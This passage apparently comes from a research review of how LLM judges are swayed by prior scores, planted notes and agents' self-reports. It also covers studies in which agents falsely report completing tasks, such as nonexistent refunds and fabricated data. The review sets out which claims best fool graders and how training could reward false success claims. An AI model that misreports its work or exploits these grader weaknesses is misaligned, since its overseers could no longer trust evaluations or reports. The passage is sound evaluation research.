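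Llama 3.1 8B is the only judge in both studies. The prior score barely changed its judgments, but "correct code" raised its acceptance of wrong programs more than any other judge's. A judge that resists one kind of cue can evidently be very susceptible to another, so a developer can't show that a grader is safe by testing it with a single cue.

### Does the value of the score matter?

In the classic anchoring experiments on people, a higher anchor produces a higher estimate. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested whether the same was true of GPT-4.1, using one piece of creative writing on which the anchoring effect was large. They showed the model prior scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9. Its average score was 5.00 with no added information, 4.80 with only a note that the text was a revision, and 4.36 with a prior score.

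Kapetanovic and colleagues also recorded the probability that the judge gave to each possible first digit of its score. With no added information, the probability was 93% for "5" and 7% for "4". With a prior score, it was almost 100% for "4", whichever of the four values the judge had seen. All four low scores thus had nearly the same effect, which they call a threshold-like pattern. The pattern appeared weakly in Llama 3.2 3B, while the two larger Llama models showed no clear response to the prior score.

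This result may not generalise. GPT-4.1 gave scores with decimals, and the first digit alone can't show a change from 4.2 to 4.6. On another text, a summary the researchers used to test remedies, GPT-4.1's scores rose by 0.27 for each extra point in the prior score. That is a difference of almost 0.8 between prior scores of 1.0 and 3.9, so the prior score's value clearly mattered there.

Even where the threshold pattern holds, the judge may have used the number. All the prior scores were below the pass mark, so each implied that an earlier evaluator had rejected the text. A judge that used only this information would respond to 1.0 and 3.9 in the same way. Prior scores on both sides of the pass mark would test this explanation, but the study had none above it.

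The study is only indirect evidence about how graders respond to a policy's praise for its own work, because of that gap and because the scores were attributed to an earlier evaluator. A control with an irrelevant number in place of the prior score would also have helped separate the score's effect from that of the attempt number beside it.

### Labels with a known answer

The study's industry data consists of 441 samples from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns comply with the rules. People had labelled each one compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older classifier, Llama 3 8B, had labelled 219 of them correctly and 222 incorrectly. GPT-4.1 then judged them again.

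On the classifier's 222 errors, GPT-4.1 gave the right label 21.6% of the time when it saw no earlier label. A note that this was a revision made little difference (23.0%). When GPT-4.1 saw the classifier's wrong label, it corrected only 11.3%, about half as many. On the other 219 samples, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5% when the researchers showed it a randomly chosen wrong label. It had labelled 167 of these samples correctly when it saw no earlier label, and it switched to the wrong label on 17 of them (10.18%).

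The experiment shows that an earlier verdict can overturn a correct judgment, but it is less clear that GPT-4.1 was unreasonable to give the label any weight. Without seeing an earlier label, GPT-4.1 was right on 48 samples in the first group and 167 in the second, or 48.8% of all 441. The old classifier had been right on 49.7%. Because the classifier was about as reliable as the judge, a judge given both records would have good reason to consider the classifier's label. Accuracy fell in the second group because the experiment replaced the classifier's correct labels with random wrong ones, and GPT-4.1 had no way to detect the change.

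### Why code was affected in only one of the studies

Prior scores mattered least in code review, where the average change was −0.05, compared with −0.28 for creative writing, −0.32 for summaries and −0.34 for factual answers. This seems to contradict the clear effect that Moon and colleagues found on code.

Differences in what the judges were grading explain much of the contradiction. Kapetanovic and colleagues' judges scored written answers to code-review tasks, using a rubric adapted from one for summaries. Moon and colleagues' judges decided whether a program was right, and without a comment their overall accuracy was between 55% and 73%, where guessing gives 50%. As in the Bayes example, a claim should influence a judge most when the judge has little evidence of its own. If the judge is undecided, even a small influence is also enough to reverse a yes-or-no verdict.

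The claims also differed, as one was a low score from an outside evaluator and the other was a favourable comment inside the work, worded like the verdict. Outside authority had little effect even in Moon and colleagues' experiment, where praise for the programmer barely changed the verdicts on programs.

The small average effect on code review may also be due to the sample. Kapetanovic and colleagues used only five code-review texts, and the effect varied more between judges there than in any other category, so the average may hide larger effects on some judges. Settling the question would require giving the same judges the same programs with both kinds of claim. The evidence so far doesn't justify treating code as a safe category for LLM judges that can't run it.

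### What happens inside a judge

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how such cues affect a judge's internal state. They first measured the effects on scores. Seven judges scored answers to 4,500 benchmark questions from 1 to 10, then scored the same answers with added notes or slight rewording. The study used seven types of cue, each in a favourable and an unfavourable version.

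One favourable cue, a note at the end of the answer saying that the response "has been carefully revised and professionally refined", is close to a self-assessment. It raised the average score given by Llama 3.1 8B from 5.84 to 6.61 and was the only favourable cue that clearly raised scores. A note saying that most earlier reviewers had rated the answer highly lowered the same judge's average to 5.38.

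Favourable cues had less effect on stronger judges. Xu and colleagues averaged the effects of five such cues, which included the note about revision but not the reviewers' praise. The average was +0.24 for Llama 3.1 8B and +0.02 for GPT-4.1. Unfavourable cues lowered the scores given by all seven judges, by an average of 0.36 for GPT-4.1 and 0.94 for Qwen3-14B, the most affected.

Human raters hardly reacted to the notes, which Xu and colleagues take as evidence that the judges overreacted. But the humans compared the two versions of each answer and could see that the main text was identical, while the judges saw one version at a time. A fairer test would show each person only one version, as the EMBER researchers did with hedged answers.

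Xu and colleagues examined the judges' internal states. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and its state after each layer is a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. The researchers recorded this state just before the judge gave its score, once for the plain answer and once for the answer with a cue. For the pairs in which the cue had changed the score by at least two points, they calculated the typical difference between the two states in several ways, such as taking a median or finding the boundary that best separated plain answers from affected ones. The result is a direction v in which the cue moves the judge's state.

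This is similar to the hedging direction that Fein and colleagues found in reward models. Fein and colleagues removed their direction, whereas Xu and colleagues pushed the state both ways along theirs, by replacing the state h at one layer with

h′ = h + αv

and letting the remaining layers run as usual. The number α sets the strength of the push. A positive α on a plain answer should make the judge score it as if the cue were there. A negative α on an answer with a cue should cancel the cue's effect.

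For the note about dissatisfied reviewers, the best positive push shifted Llama 3.1 8B's scores for plain answers by 3.4 points, twice as much as a rewrite of the text designed to have the same effect. The best negative push removed 61% of the shift that the note had caused. For two other unfavourable cues, it removed 62% of the shift caused by missing citations and 52% of the shift caused by a note that nobody had reviewed the answer.

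Pushing a model hard enough in any direction might disturb its scores, so the researchers repeated the test with random directions of the same strength. These had less than about a tenth of the effect. When they used the direction for one type of cue on another type, the effect was less than half that of the correct direction but still several times that of a random one. The cues therefore seem to affect the score through partly shared and partly separate mechanisms.

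The direction can also be used to predict bad judgments. A simple formula based on the judge's internal state predicted whether an unfavourable cue would lower the score, with an AUROC of 0.82 on three sets of questions not used to build it. A language model predicting this from the text alone reached 0.63.

The power-strip example fits this account. If a cue enters the judge's state as a separate influence on the score, the judge can understand an answer correctly and still grade it wrongly. But Xu and colleagues didn't test that example, and their evidence has limits:

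- They looked inside only three judges, all open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and did most of the work on Llama 3.1 8B.
- They built the directions from cases in which the score had moved by two points or more, so the method tells us little about judges that see a cue and resist it.
- Their main tests of pushing the state used unfavourable cues, while a policy's self-praise is favourable.
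- The tests show that moving the state along this direction is enough to change the score, but a real cue may also act in other ways.

The method also needs access to the judge's internal state, which rules it out for anyone who uses a commercial model through an interface.

### Remedies

An easier approach is to change the instructions. Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two additions to GPT-4.1's prompt. The first was an instruction to analyse each criterion step by step before scoring. The second was a warning to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and notes about revision. They tested both on the single summary mentioned earlier and on the industry data. Each cell of the table gives the figure without an earlier score or label, followed by the figure with one.

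| | Ordinary prompt | Step by step | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for the summary | 4.25 / 3.82 | 4.46 / 3.83 | 4.50 / 4.04 |
| Accuracy where the classifier was right | 76.3% / 68.5% | 68.0% / 62.6% | 74.4% / 74.4% |
| Share of the classifier's errors corrected | 21.6% / 11.3% | 36.9% / 22.5% | 29.7% / 22.5% |

Step-by-step reasoning increased the effect of the prior score on the summary's score from −0.43 to −0.63. The table shows that the increase came from the judge scoring the summary higher when no prior score was attached. With the earlier rejection attached, the score hardly changed (3.82 and 3.83).

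Reasoning had mixed results on the labels. With reasoning, GPT-4.1 corrected more of the classifier's errors but made more mistakes on samples the classifier had labeled correctly, even when it saw no earlier label. A wrong label still lowered its performance on both groups.

Results from the other two studies suggest that reasoning offers little protection. Moon and colleagues' judges all reasoned step by step, and "correct code" still influenced them. Xu and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 with and without reasoning. Under a strict grading prompt, unfavourable cues lowered its scores by 0.35 with reasoning and 0.36 without. Under a more lenient prompt, they lowered its scores by 0.86 with reasoning and 0.75 without. Once influenced, a judge can use its reasoning to justify its verdict, as the judge did with the power strips.

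The warning worked better on labels than on scores. Where the classifier had been right, a wrong label no longer lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy, although the uncertainty is about five points either way and 7 of 163 correct answers still switched to the wrong label. Where the classifier had been wrong, seeing the label still cut the share of corrections from 29.7% to 22.5%. On the summary, the value of the prior score no longer affected GPT-4.1's score, but showing a prior score still lowered it by 0.46, slightly more than with the ordinary prompt. Because only one summary was tested, we can't tell whether warnings generally fail on numerical scores or just failed on this text.

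Moon and colleagues tried to reduce the effect of a "correct code" comment by having Gemini 2.0 Flash write at least three test cases for each Python problem, then go through the program with them before giving its verdict. With this prompt, the comment raised the false-positive rate on wrong programs by 6.7 points, compared with 11.7 under the ordinary prompt. It raised acceptance of correct programs by about 8 points under both prompts.

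This also made Gemini much more likely to reject correct programs. Even when programs had no comment, the share of correct ones it accepted fell from 79.7% to 63.8%, and its overall accuracy fell from 71.6% to 66.8%. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) likewise reports that more elaborate prompts can make judges more likely to reject correct code. Gemini also never ran its tests. It worked out the program's output by reasoning and compared this with expected answers it had written itself, and either could be wrong.

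Hiding the claim from the judge is the most reliable protection in these experiments. A developer can usually leave an earlier score out of the prompt, and Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend doing so. How easily a self-assessment can be removed depends on the kind of output. A short program can strip the comments from code, as Moon and colleagues did when they prepared their data, though some comments are useful to a reviewer. In an essay or an agent's report, the claims are part of the text that the judge has to grade, and removing them would require another model that can distinguish claims about the work from the work itself.

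## Experiments on graders that can run their own checks

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that judges without tools are poor at telling false reports of success from true ones. *Veritas* (2026), which describes a system for writing automatic checks, notes that an agent can say it cancelled a booking without doing so, and that only the database shows whether it did. Claims like this should stop influencing a judge that can check the outcome itself.

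Some evidence supports this hope. In *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026), accepting agents' own reports let through false completions in 21 of 56 trials, while checking the system's state at the time of the report let through one. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) describes a judge that read only the transcript and accepted 40% of the changes that had made the work worse. This failure disappeared on a task where the transcript showed whether the work had succeeded, which indicates that the judge was capable enough but had lacked the information.

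A fixed program did the checking in the first of these studies. A tool-using judge has more room for error because it has to choose its own checks and interpret the results. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared both methods on 120 agent runs. The fixed program agreed with human graders on 113 of them, and a judge that could request extra screenshots agreed on 95. On the longer computer tasks in *AgentHorizon* (2026), the best tool-using judge reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successful and failed runs) of 80.9%. One model, Qwen 3.6 27B, scored 77.6% when it judged directly and 70.4% when it inspected the run with tools.

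### A false note about a checkable result

Brown and colleagues tested whether a claim can still influence a judge that can check it. They used about 980 agent runs from five datasets. Three came from *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for tool-using judges, and covered databases, file handling and web research. The other two were Terminal-Bench-2.0, which has command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench-Verified, which has bugs to fix in real software. Deterministic checks supplied the ground truth.

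Each judge examined each run three times, and the majority decided its verdict. It then examined the run three more times with a note in its instructions that contradicted this verdict. If the judge had passed the run, the note said that a domain expert had already reviewed it and "determined with confidence" that some requirements were unmet. If the judge had failed the run, the note said the expert had found every requirement met. The note was therefore false whenever the judge had been right. The table shows the share of each judge's correct verdicts that became wrong.

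| Dataset | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-235B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databases | 48% | 26% | 77% | 48% |
| Files | 40% | 10% | 57% | 29% |
| Web research | 36% | 27% | 14% | 6% |
| Terminal-Bench-2.0 | 39% | 18% | 33% | 14% |
| SWE-Bench-Verified | 37% | 3% | 12% | 36% |

Opus averages 40% over the five datasets, the highest of the four judges. The most extreme cell, Qwen's 77%, is 36 of 47 verdicts. Sonnet's verdicts hardly changed on SWE-Bench-Verified, but Sonnet had also produced the runs in that dataset and in Terminal-Bench-2.0, so a bias toward its own work may explain this.

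Some of these flips would have happened without a note, because judges vary from one set of runs to the next. *AJ-Bench* records a case where a judge wrote that the agent had not created the required file, but the recorded verdict was still a pass. Taking a majority of three reduces this noise, but Brown and colleagues don't subtract what remains. The remaining noise can't explain flip rates of 30% or 40%, but it matters more for their weakest note, a remark by someone who had "only skimmed this quickly", which overturned 8% of correct verdicts.

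Without a note, Opus was the most accurate of the four judges, at 76.3%. In the worst case, where notes appeared only when they were false, its accuracy would fall to 47.0%, the lowest of the four, while Sonnet's would fall from 74.7% to 66.8%. In the experiment, the note was true whenever the judge had been wrong, so it also corrected some errors. All four judges gave up wrong verdicts more readily than right ones, which suggests they did not follow the note blindly. Opus gave up 65% of its wrong verdicts and 38% of its right ones. Its accuracy still fell to 62.3%, because it had about three times as many right verdicts to lose as wrong ones to correct. Sonnet's losses and gains nearly cancelled out, leaving it at 75.1%.

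### The 200 rows

In one database task, an agent had to copy 200 customers into an existing table. When there was no note, the judge counted the new rows, confirmed that their ID numbers ran from 60 to 259, checked the fields that required specific values and compared several records with the source. It passed the run with a confidence of 0.99.

When a note stated that an expert had verified the agent's failure, the judge ran the same kinds of checks and got the same results. It then recounted the rows to reconcile its findings with the expert's claim, and again found 200. In its explanation, the judge acknowledged strong evidence of success but ended with "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." It marked the run as a failure with a confidence of 0.70 and listed the expert's statement among its evidence.

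Whether deference is an error depends on how good the expert and the judge are. If the expert is right 95% of the time, a judge whose 99% confidence in success is justified should still put the chance of success at 84% after the expert reports that the run failed. But the judges' stated confidence may be too high, since Sonnet was right on only 70% of the database runs. Starting from 70%, the same report should lower the chance of success to 11%, and deferring would be sensible. Deference is hard to defend in this example, because the judge had checked the requirements one by one and the note identified no faults.

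### How the judges reached the wrong verdict

Brown and colleagues had three language models review a sample of harmful flips. The models compared the judge's work with and without the note and assigned each flip to one of three failure modes.

- **Over-trust:** the judge reaches the right conclusion, then reverses it to agree with the note, as in the migration example. This accounted for 75% of harmful flips for Opus and 67% for Sonnet. The two open-weight judges (models anyone can download) had smaller shares, with more of their flips in the other two modes.
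- **Hallucination:** the judge invents a fact or a requirement. After confirming that an agent had sorted nine files correctly by size, one judge decided that the official check probably looked in a different directory. It had just run a command showing that the agent had worked in the directory under evaluation.
- **Under-investigation:** the judge stops at the first sign that the note is right.

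The published example of under-investigation is the closest to a false claim of success. An agent had to analyse a company database of about 300,000 employees, but it created its own tables with 12 rows and analysed those instead. Without a note, the judge made 30 tool calls, found the substitution by counting the rows in the real tables, and rated the work 25% complete. With a note saying that all requirements were met, it made 11 tool calls and never queried the real tables, although it saw the same list of tables. It noticed that the agent seemed to have made up sample data, but called this a "minor concern" and rated the work 95% complete.

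Three people also labelled 97 of the flips, all on whether the task had succeeded. They attributed 73% to over-trust, 18% to under-investigation and 9% to hallucination. The models had labelled 26 of the same flips as hallucination, nearly three times as many as the people did, so the models' figures for how often judges invent evidence are probably too high.

More checking may not help a judge that checks well and then defers to the note anyway. For the two Claude judges, runs with more turns of investigation had more harmful flips (correlations of 0.21 for Opus and 0.23 for Sonnet). For the open-weight judges, longer runs had fewer (−0.12 for Qwen and −0.27 for GPT-OSS), which fits their larger share of flips from stopping too early. These correlations are weak, and nobody controlled how long the judges worked. A difficult case may both take more turns and be easier to reverse. A judge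 that finds evidence against the note may also keep looking for a way to reconcile the two, as the judge of the migration did when it recounted the rows. The result therefore doesn't show that extra checking causes the error, but it is evidence against extra checking as a fix.

### Which notes work

To find out which features of the note mattered, Brown and colleagues gave Sonnet failed runs and a list of seven or nine possible faults, depending on the dataset. Sonnet marked faults from the list, then read a note about those it had left unmarked. They measured what percentage of the unmarked faults it marked after reading the note.

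| What varied | Share of remaining faults marked |
|---|---|
| Note asserts the faults / asks the judge to verify them | 65% / 22% |
| Source: domain expert / reviewer / none named / automated checker / earlier LLM judge | 80% / 69% / 62% / 54% / 38% |
| Certainty: "definitely" / "likely" / "appearing" / "possibly" | 62% / 41% / 35% / 22% |
| Place: judge's instructions / user message after the run / agent's message after the run | 77% / 66% / 43% |

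The assertion mattered a great deal, since a note that named an expert but asserted nothing had about as much effect as irrelevant text of the same length. This may help explain why praise for an expert programmer barely affected judges of code in Moon and colleagues' experiment. Their sentences were mostly about who wrote the program, while Brown and colleagues' expert had supposedly inspected the particular run and reached a verdict.

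A claim with no named source still had most of the effect of one attributed to an expert, so a policy could influence the judge without inventing an expert. But none of the notes named the agent itself as the source, and a judge has reason to discount an agent's opinion of its own work.

The last row of the table is closer to self-assessment. Brown and colleagues took the strongest note, in which an expert confidently asserted every fault, and placed it in the record as if it were one of the agent's own messages. The effect fell from 77% to 43%. Repeating the note did not restore the effect, which was 34% with five copies scattered through the record and 42% with 25 copies. A policy that keeps repeating a claim may gain nothing over stating it once.

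The comparison differs from a policy praising itself, because the planted message reported an expert's unfavourable opinion. An agent that passes on criticism of its own work is more believable than one that passes on praise, so the 43% could be too high for self-praise. All the runs had also failed, and nobody had established which faults they contained, so the figures measure how far the judge moved but not how much of that movement was wrong.

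### Severity, leniency and passing tests

Falsely reporting success helps a policy only if the judge then accepts bad work. For the pass-or-fail verdicts, Brown and colleagues calculated separately how often a note falsely reporting failure made judges reject good work and how often a note falsely reporting success made them accept bad work.

| Dataset | Good work rejected | Bad work accepted |
|---|---|---|
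| Databases | 61% | 34% |
| Files | 50% | 18% |
| Web research | 53% | 14% |
| Terminal-Bench-2.0 | 28% | 5% |
| SWE-Bench-Verified | 21% | 36% |

A good deal of the headline 40% thus comes from false accusations, which a policy has no reason to make against itself. Brown and colleagues offer two possible reasons why SWE-Bench-Verified is the exception: the judges may have seen this well-known benchmark in training, and its runs contain passing tests, which make it hard to persuade a judge that the work failed.

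The tests could also explain the leniency. An agent that fails one of these tasks has usually passed its own tests and concluded that it succeeded. A judge that correctly fails the run has to discount those results, and a note claiming success agrees with them. If this is right, a false claim of success has the most support in the dataset most like everyday coding work. The 36% figure calls for some caution because it rests on the failed runs, which are a minority of the dataset.

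A test can really pass without supporting what an agent reports. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reported its fix as "deployed and healthy" in production, although the health check that passed was for the previous version of the software.

Running code is a weaker safeguard when the policy wrote the tests. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a tool-using judge of whole software projects that often read the code without running anything. When it did run tests, it sometimes used the ones already in the project instead of writing its own. It also repaired bugs before grading the code and excused failed tests. All of this happened without any planted note. The judge initially picked the best of up to four candidate projects on 57.9% of tasks. Successive changes to its instructions raised this to 67.4%, but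 a still more detailed set of rules brought it back down to 59.6%.

### What the remedies saved and what they cost

Brown and colleagues tried four remedies with Sonnet. The first was an added line warning that any earlier review or stated outcome might be unreliable. The second was a checklist that required specific evidence for each requirement. The third was a page of advice drawn from the judge's past runs, including a rule that an agent's claims are unverified until the judge checks them. The fourth was a second pass, without tools, that overturned any failing verdict that did not cite a specific fault.

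| Remedy | Right verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| Warning | 5% | 12% |
| Evidence checklist | 16% | 19% |
| Distilled advice | 8% | 13% |
| Second pass | 16% | 29% |

Brown and colleagues emphasise the lost corrections, and argue that a judge should weigh earlier verdicts against its own evidence instead of ignoring them. But the two columns have different denominators. If a judge is right on 75 of 100 runs, the note with no remedy makes about 13 or 14 of those 75 verdicts wrong and corrects 7 or 8 of the other 25, a net loss of 6. With the warning, about 4 verdicts become wrong and 3 are corrected, so the judge is almost as accurate as it would be without the note. With the checklist, the net loss is about 7, slightly worse than with no remedy.

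Many of the lost corrections were also lucky. Across all four judges without remedies, Brown and colleagues classed 29% of the helpful flips as deference to a note that happened to be true, 38% as a new reading of old evidence, and only 33% as the result of better investigation. In one case of better investigation, an agent had claimed that a film appeared on a director's published list of favourites, and the website blocked the judge. Without a note, the judge assumed the claim was plausible. With a note that the work was incomplete, it found an archived copy of the page, and the film wasn't on it.

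The warning's success may not carry over to other claims, because its writers knew what kind of note the judge would see.

### Varying the agent's own account

No published experiment seems to both give a judge tools and vary what the agent itself claims. Brown and colleagues' supposed expert provides only an indirect bound on the effect of such claims. Two studies come close, but the judges in one couldn't run checks, and those in the other were given the decisive evidence.

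*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) used real final messages from 21 configurations of coding agents, each working on 100 software issues. Three judges read each code change under three conditions: alone, with the agent's message about it, and with the same agent's message about a different issue. The matching message did not noticeably increase how often the judges accepted wrong changes, and the 95% intervals rule out an average increase of more than about 1 to 3.5 percentage points. This is the best evidence that ordinary self-reports have little effect, at least when the judge can read the work itself and the prompt focuses on that work. However, the agents had not learned to write their messages for these judges, as a policy trained on the judges' grades might.

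The other study, *Don't Read the Log* (Jian Xu, 2026), kept a generated video fixed and varied the log of the system that had made it. The judges saw 16 frames and had to decide whether a requested event, such as drinking from a mug, had happened. People had labelled the event as visibly missing in 59 of the 109 clips. Three open-weight judges accepted 7% to 19% of these failures without a log, and 78% to 90% with a log that recorded the event as present. The log hardly affected GPT-5.4-mini (12% without, 14% with) and did not change the results of GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 5, although Opus 5 judged only ten of the failed clips.

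The log was much less effective at getting the open-weight judges to accept real videos that clearly showed a different action. It worked on the generated clips because the person almost did what the user had asked, which left the judges unsure. Even on the clear videos, a log that denied the event cut the acceptance of correct clips from over 80% to between 0% and 21%. As with Brown and colleagues' notes, an unfavourable claim had more effect than a favourable one when the evidence was strong.

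Even when told to use only the frames, the open-weight judges accepted 41% to 63% of the failures. Xu therefore proposes giving a judge only the evidence that can settle each requirement: frames for what the video shows, and the log for what the system did. In a simulated repair loop that regenerates rejected clips, this raised the share of truly successful clips from 28% to 86% with an 8-billion-parameter judge. Average costs tripled because the system had to redo failures that the judge had previously accepted.

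An agent's report can't always be hidden from the grader, since it may be the only guide to a long piece of work. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) uses the report as a source of claims to check. One step extracts the claims, later steps turn them into checks and run them, and the verdict comes with the results and a list of anything unresolved. On 445 runs from Terminal-Bench 2.1, this system was more accurate than the strongest LLM judge it was compared with. The comparison measured overall accuracy, so a test with deliberately false claims would be needed to show whether separating extraction from checking also prevents anchoring.

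## Observations of agents that report success they did not achieve

Agents also make false claims about their work when no experimenter causes them to. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Laksh Advani counted such claims in 9,876 runs by customer-service agents and 1,879 runs by agents that operate personal apps. Programs had checked the final state of the environment in every run, so the ground truth did not depend on what the agent said.

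A *false success* is a failed run in which the agent reports that it completed the task. For example, an agent may tell a customer that a $686 refund has gone to their card when the database has no record of one. In an *honest failure*, the agent admits that it could not do the task or hands the customer over to a person.

### How often it happens

The customer-service runs come from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which a simulated user brings the agent a request. Agents built on eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, failed 1,730 of the 9,876 runs. Advani sorted these failures by searching each closing message for certain phrases, counting those with phrases such as "successfully" or "has been" as false successes and those with phrases such as "I cannot" as honest failures. Messages with both kinds of phrase or neither counted as ambiguous.

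| Domain | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

Human readers agreed with 91.5% of the labels in a sample of 200 runs. The method can still count a true statement as a false report of success. For example, if an agent gives a refund that the company's rules forbid and then says it gave the refund, the run fails and the message matches the search.

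The rate may be low in telecom because the simulated customer can check the state of the service independently. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, because telecom is the only such domain and produced just 15 false successes. Telecom tasks involve troubleshooting devices, whereas many of the search phrases are about refunds, bookings and cancellations, so the rate may be low only because the search finds fewer claims there.

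The rate varied even more between models, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The two Claude models had rates between 30% and 35%. These figures pool the three domains, so a model that failed mostly in telecom would look more honest than one that failed mostly in retail. Qwen3-Max-Thinking is a reasoning model, but its reasoning often contained arguments that the requested action should have worked instead of checks on whether it had.

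The app runs come from AppWorld, where agents handle tasks such as payments, shopping and music. An agent ends its work by writing "success" or "fail" in a database field, so there are no phrases to interpret. Two of the four agent designs never wrote "fail", so Advani excluded them. The other two produced 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, and in 75.8% of them the agent had written "success". The rate was 88% on the easiest tasks and 70% on the hardest. All four models behind these agents date from 2024 or earlier.

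The published counts also let us calculate how strong these reports were as evidence. The two designs wrote "success" 2,014 times, and 1,425 of those reports were false. They wrote "fail" 454 times, and the run had failed every time. Of the runs with a recorded status, 24% had succeeded, compared with 29% of those reported as successes. A report of success therefore had a likelihood ratio, as used in the earlier Bayes example, of only 1.3. A grader given these frequencies should have put little weight on a report of success and treated a report of failure as conclusive.

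### The honest report gets the worse grade

Advani gave 295 of the customer-service runs to five LLM judges. The set had roughly equal numbers of true successes, false successes and honest failures. The judges had no tools. They read the record of each run, including the results of the agent's tool calls, then judged whether the agent had completed the task and reported their confidence.

The table gives each judge's AUROC for separating false successes from true ones, where 0.5 is chance.

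| Judge | Full record | Without closing message | Without any of the agent's messages | With task specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 | 0.632 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.545 | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.479 | 0.528 |
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 | 0.529 |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.550 | not tested |

Two more prompts, one using a checklist and one asking for a turn-by-turn review of the run, scored no higher than 0.590. Even the benchmark's own list of expected actions didn't help much.

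Advani then compared false successes with honest failures. All of these runs had failed, so a judge that detected this would rate both kinds alike, giving an AUROC of 0.5. Across the 25 combinations of judge and prompt, the AUROC was between 0.18 and 0.30. This means that in a random pair with one run of each kind, the judge rated the honest one as more likely to have failed about 70% to 82% of the time.

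Advani's description of the judges as "anti-correlated with truth" on this comparison is too strong, because the right answer for both kinds of run was failure. An agent's admission of failure is also strong evidence that it failed, so a judge should be more confident about a run that includes one. The judges erred by being lenient with runs in which the agent falsely claimed success.

The reason for the difference hardly matters when a policy is trained on such scores. Suppose a policy fails a hard task eight times, admitting failure in four attempts and claiming success in the other four. If a judge like these supplies the reward, the four false claims will mostly score higher, and the update will make such claims more probable. On a task that the policy sometimes completes, rewarding true successes should counteract this effect, but these judges could barely distinguish true successes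 from false ones. The policy would therefore gain much more reward from never admitting failure than from completing the task.

Nobody has trained a policy on these particular judges, but fabricated claims of completion become more common in training experiments with other graders. Training on these judges would also remove admissions of failure, which were the only reports in AppWorld that a reader could rely on.

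### Is the closing message to blame?

Advani attributes the judges' failure to anchoring on the confident language of the closing message. The evidence for this is mixed.

Deleting the closing message raised the best judge's AUROC from 0.576 to 0.640 and the average across the five judges by 0.03. These changes could be noise, because with about 100 runs of each kind, an AUROC near 0.5 is uncertain by about 0.08 in either direction.

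But this is a poor test of anchoring, because true and false successes can both end with a confident message. A judge that anchors on such messages will grade both higher and leave their order unchanged, just as the "correct code" comment made judges accept more right programs and more wrong ones. Deleting the message removes its influence but doesn't give the judge a new way to tell the two apart. The small gain does show that the judges couldn't recognise the failures from the rest of the record.

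Advani's explanation fits the comparison with honest failures less well. The range of 0.18 to 0.30 includes prompts that left out the agent's closing message or all of its messages. Something else in the record made honest failures look worse, perhaps the tool errors or the actions the agent never attempted.

The AppWorld runs support the same conclusion. Agents in these runs write no closing message, and three judges saw only the list of each agent's app calls and sometimes the task. Their AUROC for false successes against honest failures ranged from 0.27 to 0.54. Advani counts this as another failure to detect false success, but all 200 runs had failed, so a judge that correctly failed every run would also have scored 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5's range of 0.27 to 0.37 is more informative, because it shows that the model rated honest failures as worse than false successes even when it had no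 self-assessment to read.

Agents that admitted failure had often retried the same action several times or gone back to work after reporting, while agents that claimed success had mostly looked things up without changing anything. Advani suggests that the judges took a long and complex series of calls as a sign of success, but the published results include no separate test of this.

The best evidence that the closing message matters comes from an appendix experiment in which GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of 50 honest failures in a confident style. For example, "I'm unable to process this refund" became a statement that the refund had gone through. Among the 45 runs with an explicit admission of failure, the rewriting reversed the verdict on 11 (24%) for each of the two graders, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rest of each run was unchanged, so the rewriting caused the reversals, but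 with 45 runs the true rate could be anywhere between about 14% and 39%.

The rewriting removed an admission and added a claim, so it is unclear which change affected the verdicts. The experiments with high and low confidence scores had the same ambiguity. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* found that agents' ordinary messages about their code hardly increased the acceptance of wrong changes compared with no message. If that result carries over to customer service, the change in verdicts comes mainly from removing the admission. Confident wording would then be one cue among several, and probably not the strongest.

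### Why counting words worked better

Advani also trained simple classifiers to detect false successes from counts of the words and word pairs in a run. On customer-service tasks not seen in training, the classifiers separated false successes from true ones with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85. A neural network with 184 million parameters trained on the same labels did no better.

The classifiers had an advantage over the judges because they had learned from thousands of labelled runs on the same benchmark, while the judges had no examples. Advani had also selected the false successes by searching for phrases such as "has been", whereas a true success could end in any words. Those phrases were among the classifier's most useful features, so part of its success may come from detecting the phrases used in the search.

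Advani checked for this in two ways. Removing the 30 most useful features lowered the AUROC by only 0.001, and training on everything except the closing message gave an AUROC of 0.924, compared with 0.934 for the closing message alone. These results are reassuring but not decisive, because the checks appear to divide the runs at random. The same task can therefore occur in both training and testing, and the classifier may recognise tasks on which agents often fail.

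The comparison with the judges also makes the gap look larger than it is. When each method flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%. But the published precision and recall imply that false successes made up about 7% of the runs in the classifier's test and about 45% in the judge's. At 45%, even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of the runs could have caught only about 22% of the false successes. AUROC does not depend on these proportions, so the classifier's 0.83 against the judge's 0.64 is a fairer comparison.

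The method stops working well in several situations:

- A classifier trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.70. Adding 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised the simplest version to 0.83.
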